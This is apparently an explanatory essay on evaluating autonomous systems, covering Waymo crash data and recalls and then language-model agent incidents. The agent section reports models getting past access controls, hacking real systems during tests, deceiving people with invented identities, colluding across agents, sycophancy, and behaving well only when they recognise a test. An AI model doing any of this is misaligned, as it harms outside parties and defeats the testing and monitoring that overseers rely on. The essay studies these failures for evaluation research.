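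The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the expected 169. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the difference (9 against an expected 13) was not statistically significant. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's summary.

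The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, independently analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even tiny bumps that most people would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident description and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported. They then compared Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers as a ratio, where 1 means the rates are equal.

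| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

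The overall reduction of 68% is well established for these cars in these places, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a substantial worsening. Waymo's newer data, with more than five times the mileage, show significant reductions in injuries to both groups, but these reductions depend on Waymo's own estimate of the rate for human drivers.

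Deaths are still too rare to judge, as Waymo acknowledges. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, human drivers would have about six such involvements in 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 2% chance of at most one, and a 6% chance of at most two. So whether the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level could depend on a second death.

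At least one fatal crash has already involved a Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Their estimates for Phoenix are much closer, at 1.95 and 1.33.

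Underreporting explains the Phoenix gap. About 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo divides the police figures by 0.68, which raises 1.33 to 1.96. In San Francisco the same correction only raises 1.27 to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crowded districts have more crashes, so comparing a taxi downtown with a commuter in the suburbs would be unfair. But the adjustment makes a large difference to the result, as Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76%. For all the crashes they judged worth reporting, the reduction there was only 35%.

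A fleet can look more dangerous than it is when its crash rate is compared with a benchmark that counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number instead of the second would make its relative crash rate look about 1.7 times as high as it should.

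Some critics object to the comparison with average drivers, who include distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that Waymo's results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Old cars appear to explain little of the difference in insurance claims, however. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones.

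The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo cannot calculate the on-road crash rate of attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, though it does compare its software with such a driver in its work on collision avoidance. Teoh and colleagues add that outperforming the average driver does not by itself make a car "safe".

Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which reduces the number of people they can injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Driving empty therefore can't explain most of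 the improvement.

A more basic problem is that the federal government requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, which outsiders need to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes by comparing each crash type's share of the total. This method would not reveal that a company's cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers if the mix of crash types were the same.

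Nearly all the crash descriptions also have some text blacked out, and a few are blacked out completely, so deployment can produce a great deal of evidence that only the operator sees. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the present data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

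### Faults that appeared on public roads

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo found this event by monitoring its cars on the road, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The fault affected software released from 20 August onwards. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated them all by 17 November.

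The school district in Austin counted at least 19 illegal passes, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. None of them caused a collision, so crash rates would not have revealed the fault.

An earlier simulation could easily have included this situation. School buses with flashing lights and stop arms are a standard sight on American roads, and Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. A tester can script when the arm folds in and check whether the car waits. The case shows that Waymo's tests missed an important fault, but it doesn't show that only deployment could have found it.

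The fix was hard to evaluate. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether it had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings by federal investigators. A simulator could include a remote worker who gives wrong answers, but testers would have to think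 of the worker as part of the system.

A flooded road revealed a different fault. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo restricted its service the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may slow down without stopping after detecting the water. Testers could have looked for that fault without simulating how water looks to a car's sensors, which is difficult. They could have given the planning software input marking the lane ahead as flooded and observed its response.

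The hardest of these cases to anticipate involved a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, then drove on, dragging her underneath. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

A simulator could reproduce this sequence, but only if someone thought to keep the simulation running after the car hit somebody, because the dragging came later. The simulator would also have to reproduce what the sensors could detect of a person under the car. Deployment revealed the fault without anyone having to imagine it first, but a person was seriously injured.

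### Why more miles do not finish the evaluation

An evaluation of a fleet's past driving applies to its future driving only if the cars and their surroundings stay similar, and both change.

Waymo updates its software regularly but calculates crash rates across all versions, because separate figures for each would be much less certain. Its fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a version in use for eleven weeks would cover about 43 million miles. Even if nobody died during that time, the zero-failure bound would rule out only death rates above about 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the rate for human drivers.

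Combining miles from different software versions assumes that each version drives much like the last. That is often reasonable, since an update may change only a small part of the software. But the school-bus recall covers only software from 20 August 2025 onwards, and miles driven before that date are no evidence about a fault that the update introduced.

Cars encounter new situations when they start driving on new roads. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period of the IIHS study, so those 50 million miles include no freeway construction zones. Waymo later expanded onto freeways, paused that service in May 2026, and decided in June to recall cars that could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. The remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is software that better avoids and recognises these zones. The five areas in Waymo's crash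 data also get hardly any snow, so the data cannot show how its cars would handle a Chicago winter.

Even in a city where the cars already operate, local evidence can be limited. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles around Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 on average over the same distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

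Other road users may also change their behaviour as driverless cars become common. Ladkin (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, agreed with Thomas's suggestion that cyclists might get used to driverless cars leaving them more room than human drivers do. If they then rode less cautiously, human drivers might hit more of them. This is a conjecture, but such crashes would be missing from the robotaxis' crash record because no robotaxi would be involved.

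### Simulating the cases that miles rarely supply

A developer can create a dangerous situation in a simulator instead of waiting 100 million miles for it to occur on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

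This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road data can't yet provide. But it assumes that the reconstructions are accurate and that the other driver would have acted the same way whatever the Waymo did. The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had. A car that avoids all of them might still have accidents of its own, as Cruise's did.

Testers can also estimate how often failures would occur on the road by using importance sampling, the method that analysts use to reweight recorded data. They make dangerous situations much more common in the simulator than on the road, then correct for this. Let x be a traffic situation, p(x) its probability on the road, q(x) its probability in the simulator, and F(x) equal 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. With n simulated runs, the estimated failure rate is

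(1/n) Σ_i F(x_i) p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one street in 10 million, and testers make this happen on one simulated street in 10. They correct for this by counting each such run as one millionth of a run. If the car hits the child in 200 of 10,000 runs, the estimated rate is 200 × 0.000001 / 10,000, or one collision per 50 million streets, so the car would have to drive down about 50 million real streets to have one such collision. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that a method of this kind, in which the simulated vehicles learn to create dangerous situations, made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

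The speed depends on assumptions that the simulator can't check. If children really run out five times as often as the testers think, the true collision rate is five times their estimate, and a million more simulated runs wouldn't correct the error. Records from deployed cars can help show how often children run out, because this happens much more often than collisions with them. The simulated car must also brake and see as the real one does, and the simulated child must react realistically. Limited tests on a closed track can check the brakes without endangering anyone.

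Importance sampling also requires q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible, just as an old log has to contain the actions a new policy would take. If the testers never include a person trapped under the car, that situation adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, however many runs they do.

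## Case reports of language-model agents on real systems

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can work out how often its cars crash. Developers of language-model agents seldom publish anything comparable. Most of the evidence about how these agents fail in real use comes from case reports, in which a developer or tester describes something that went wrong.

A case report can show that a failure is possible and that earlier tests missed it. It can't show how often the failure happens, because it omits most sessions that went well and developers choose which failures to disclose. It also can't show that no offline test would have caught the failure, since that depends on which tests someone could reasonably have built beforehand, as with the school buses that Waymo's cars passed.

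### An update that passed its A/B test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company acknowledged that such behaviour can endanger users' mental health, but did not report how many people were harmed.

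OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the staff who chat with each new model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the offline evaluations and A/B test looked good, but neither measured sycophancy.

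The A/B test was itself a small deployment, and it missed the problem too. It measured, among other things, how often users gave a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update had added a training reward based on the same kind of feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. Training may therefore have pushed the model towards flattery, which the A/B test would then have scored as an improvement. Deffayet and colleagues warned of a similar problem when developers train and evaluate a recommender with the same importance weights.

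An offline test could probably have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, but it started adding sycophancy tests to its release process only after the rollback. Testing the update's changes separately would not have revealed the problem, because each had looked beneficial individually and OpenAI's early assessment was that they caused the sycophancy in combination.

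### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It then behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

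In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal messaging channel, but the contest instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access, then submitted its entry. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. The consequences were mild and arguably useful to the other contestants. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked around a control that had blocked it.

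OpenAI had designed its earlier evaluations for models that worked for shorter periods. Those models usually stopped when they met a barrier, so a tester would have learned little about what happens after the fiftieth attempt. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 2% chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts succeeds about 6% of the time, while one that makes 60 attempts succeeds about 70% of the time. Both could look harmless in a test that ends after three attempts. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Controls that judge one action at a time don't help much, because an unacceptable sequence can be made up of steps that each look acceptable.

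OpenAI presents this as a reason to deploy models gradually and learn from what happens. But the contest entry came from an internal evaluation, and a sealed copy of the same task might have revealed the same persistence if run long enough. Live use helped mainly by showing the developers what to test. They turned the failures into offline evaluations, and report that improving the model's results on these made it behave more safely in real use. They give no figures, but if this is right, offline tests can predict behaviour over long runs once testers know what to include.

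Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. The replays also didn't match the original sessions exactly, because the model doesn't make the same choices every time. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

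### Tests that became deployments

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. They usually intend this as an offline test, but if the model's commands reach other people's computers, it becomes a deployment that the owners of those computers have not agreed to.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because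 of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

The runs affected outside organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact before publishing its findings had not noticed anything.

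The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model, the newest, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic says this fits a pattern of newer models behaving better, but warns against relying on it. Each model had a different task, so the comparison is weak.

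Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Four of the six runs also used the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and those four might not have happened if the scenario's designers had picked another name.

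The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger search later uncovered a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Records of how real systems responded to these agents existed, but they contributed nothing to the evaluation until someone read them.

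The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident faster. According to its *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had run seven models on one challenge a total of 122 times, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

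In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened it safely in isolation. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. The people involved still had to deal with an attack without knowing it was part of a government test, and AISI says that in several cases their vigilance was almost the only thing that prevented a worse result.

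Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are hard to interpret as failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. A simulator that resets everything after each run would not have produced this dependence between runs. In real use, an agent can change the situations that other agents face as well as its own.

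AISI identifies several contributing causes that better preparation could have removed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by exceeding the intended limits. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't explain how they were allowed to use internet access. However, some agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

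On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations attempted to cheat, that is, to complete the task by taking an out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Ordinary evaluations had therefore already revealed the general tendency, but the live incident showed how far it could go, including the sustained deception of real people.

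The records of such incidents need checking as well. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so investigators can't assume that a transcript shows what an agent did.

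### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed offline test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A test may contain cues that real use lacks, and the model can respond to them, for example by behaving well only when they are present.

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, f₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and f₀ its rate in the others. The test then gives a misbehaviour rate of

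m = a f₁ + (1 − a) f₀

If a model never mistakes real work for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in real use will be close to f₀, the rate when it doesn't think it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises half its tests, always behaves well in those, and otherwise misbehaves 2% of the time. Testing would give a rate of 1%, half the true one, and more runs wouldn't correct the error. Testing can also overstate the rate. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real would look dangerous in tests but be harmless in use, as long as it could tell the two apart.

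In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

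OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates for newer models and describes the tests of a model released in September 2026. Apollo used six artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models.

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
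| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replay of real coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replay of real coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding sessions | Several | 0.76% |

The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that testers can make models less aware of being tested by starting from real work. The figures are probably too low, because they count only awareness that models put into words. In the original sessions, a few models mistook real work for a test, as Claude did on the open internet.

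In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

METR (2026) raised the same concern in its review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users' work. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment test results. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

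Deployment thus provided evidence that the tests could not, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone would have noticed an incident. When METR wrote this in March, an early version of the same model had already accessed outside systems, and nobody would find out for another five months. That happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't refute METR's point, but it shows that a record can show no incidents because nobody has looked closely enough.

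### Finding the failure in a simulation

AISI's next study is the best evidence that testers can find this kind of failure without letting a model reach real systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put it in a simulated copy of a difficult hacking challenge, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to all its commands, so it could not affect a real computer.

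Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of the challenge, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Among other things, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet. The tests took place before the release, but AISI published these results after it, on 28 September 2026.

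Testers discovered this behaviour without deploying Astra, which counts against the claim that an agent must be deployed before anyone can find its important faults. However, AISI knew what to look for because it based the simulation on the earlier incidents, in which other models had been deployed by accident. AISI acknowledges that finding failures no previous model has shown remains an unsolved problem.

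The rate also depends on the test conditions. Astra's filters against hacking were off, and OpenAI says its standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. At release, OpenAI published lower figures from AISI's tests, with 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and 2 in 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission, which a human supervisor might have refused, but it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated that as approval.

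AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that its targets were simulated, the 29.2% figure would greatly overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had attacked real systems after wrongly dismissing them as simulated, so a model's stated belief that a target is fake offers little reassurance.

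Astra did better on a different offline test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in that incident, and planted tempting targets outside the scope of the task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns against concluding from this result that Astra respects the limits of a hacking task, because the test covers only two planted targets in one kind of challenge.

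Simulations can also make a model look more capable than it would be in reality. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no security staff responding to the attack, no real users and none of the old, untidy systems that most organisations have. A configuration error also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

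In the incident on the real internet, a suspicious maintainer stopped the worst attack. A simulation can predict the outcome of such an attack only if it also reproduces how such maintainers react.

### Replaying real work to forecast behaviour

Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real user requests. Williams and colleagues did this with recorded chats, and OpenAI has since extended the approach to tool-using agents in its tests of Astra.

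The researchers took 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. They kept each conversation up to the last turn and let Astra produce that turn, which could involve running commands. A language model generated the results of those commands, using a reconstructed copy of the files. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers had another model compare each new turn with the original and guess which was real. It picked Astra's simulated turn as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

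An automated monitor then looked for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Astra's rate was 53% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%, treating the two counts as independent. Milder problems were also less common with Astra, occurring in 13.6% of tasks compared with 19.5% for Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

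In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages, with no sign that anyone had given it permission. An invented test might not have included this situation, because it depends on incidental details of a real workplace. The replay revealed the behavior without letting the new model take live actions on anyone's messages.

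The replay is closed-loop only in the last turn. Earlier models produced everything before it, so the test doesn't contain the situations Astra would have created over a long session. This matters most for persistent models like the one OpenAI paused, whose failures developed over hours. OpenAI also treats the results as evidence mainly about use by its own staff, because outside customers give the model different work.

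The apparent improvement may be partly due to the monitor, which judged each turn by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, so the monitor could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. It would have the same weakness in real use, so comparing its flags before and after release would not show how much of the improvement is real. Someone would have to check a sample of sessions by another method, such as looking at which files and accounts the model had changed.

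## Staged deployment and the limits of testing by deploying

Nashed and colleagues conclude that developers must deploy an agent to evaluate it fully. They then ask how anyone can do that safely and what would motivate developers to try, but leave both questions open. Engineers can make a live test cheaper and less dangerous in several ways, but each also hides some of the failures the test is meant to find.

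A live test takes money and time, partly because the whole system has to work before the test can start. It can also hurt people, including bystanders, who unlike users usually get nothing in return for the risk. Lambert and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface, which leaves pedestrians responsible for staying out of its way. Some harm, such as a leak of medical records, can't be undone. The people at risk also may not have consented to it, like a cyclist riding next to a robotaxi.

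### Shadow mode and human supervision

In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs and proposes actions, while the existing controller or a person chooses which actions to take. The agent's proposals change nothing, so shadow mode is an offline test, even though it runs inside the real system. Its advantage over a recording is that the inputs are current, arrive at full speed and include whatever faults the sensors have that day. Developers can use it to find crashes, slow responses and plainly wrong proposals.

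In shadow mode, the existing controller helps to produce every input the agent receives. If the power plant ran its price-cutting policy in shadow mode for a year, the policy would propose a cut every morning, but the plant would keep its old price and the log would contain no days at the lower price. DrivoR, the driving model that often missed turns when it approached them too fast, would have looked better in shadow mode because the human driver would have slowed down before the turns.

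Shadow mode also reveals little about long sequences of actions. If an agent disagrees with the existing controller on a random 5% of steps, the two agree on every step in only 36% of 20-step episodes (0.95^20). Only those episodes unfold as they would have under the agent, and in them the agent proposed the same actions the controller took.

Under human supervision, the agent does act, but a person watches and can overrule it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, propose scoring a supervised agent by

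S = E[α₁ Σ_t r(s_t, π(s_t)) − α₂ Σ_t 1{π(s_t) ≠ π^E(s_t)}]

The first sum is the reward over an episode, and the second counts the steps on which the agent's choice differs from that of the human expert, π^E. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each sum matters. To choose among several trained agents, the operator repeatedly runs the one with the highest total of average score so far and a bonus that shrinks each time that agent runs. In experiments on robot movement and traffic lights, this method found the best agent in about 100 trials.

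The score penalises disagreements, but a supervisor who steps in also prevents the operator from seeing what would have happened next. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 episodes, and the supervisor catches 95% of these mistakes. The trial will have one accident in 20,000 episodes, and the rate will rise twentyfold when the supervisor leaves. Counting interventions would give a better estimate, but not an exact one, because some supervisors step in when the agent would have recovered by itself, and others stop paying attention after weeks without a problem.

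### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound supports it

Before deploying a new policy, developers can require statistical evidence that it will do at least as well as the current one. An off-policy estimate isn't enough, because it may be too high by chance. Developers need a lower bound that the policy's true value exceeds with, say, 95% confidence.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows why the obvious lower bound on a policy's value, from Hoeffding's inequality, fails. The bound subtracts b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the average over n logged episodes, where δ is the allowed chance of error and b is the largest value any single episode could contribute. In the paper's example, a simplified mountain-car task, rewards lie between 0 and 1, but an importance weight can multiply a reward many times over, so b is more than a billion. With 100,000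 logged episodes, the estimated value was 0.191 and the lower bound was −5,831,000.

They solve this by capping each weighted reward at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's true value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here Ȳ is the average of the capped values and s² is their sample variance. If c is too high, the last term is large, and if c is too low, capping removes too much of the average. In the mountain-car task, the best c was about 100 and the lower bound rose to 0.154. They choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the guarantee requires c to be independent of the data used to calculate the bound.

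The second test used an advertising simulator fitted to records from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps, the policy chose between two kinds of advertisement. The old policy produced 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086, or 12% more. With 2 million episodes, all logged under the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, only slightly above the old policy's result.

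They thought such a small guaranteed gain might not cover the cost of switching, so they logged another 3 million episodes under the old policy, which raised the bound to 0.0803. A website with 200,000 visitors a day could collect the first 2 million episodes in ten days, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that the method needs too much data for fields like robotics.

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) searches for a better policy and returns it only if the lower bound on its performance is at least as high as a baseline, usually the current policy's estimated performance. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in place. This is a form of safe policy improvement, which aims to replace a policy only with one that is very likely to be at least about as good.

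The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate policy and the rest to test it. Testing two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, could raise the chance of releasing a bad policy to 10%. In the mountain-car task, the strict bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes. A version based on resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. Even so, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed in this task were worse than the baseline, well within the 5% allowed.

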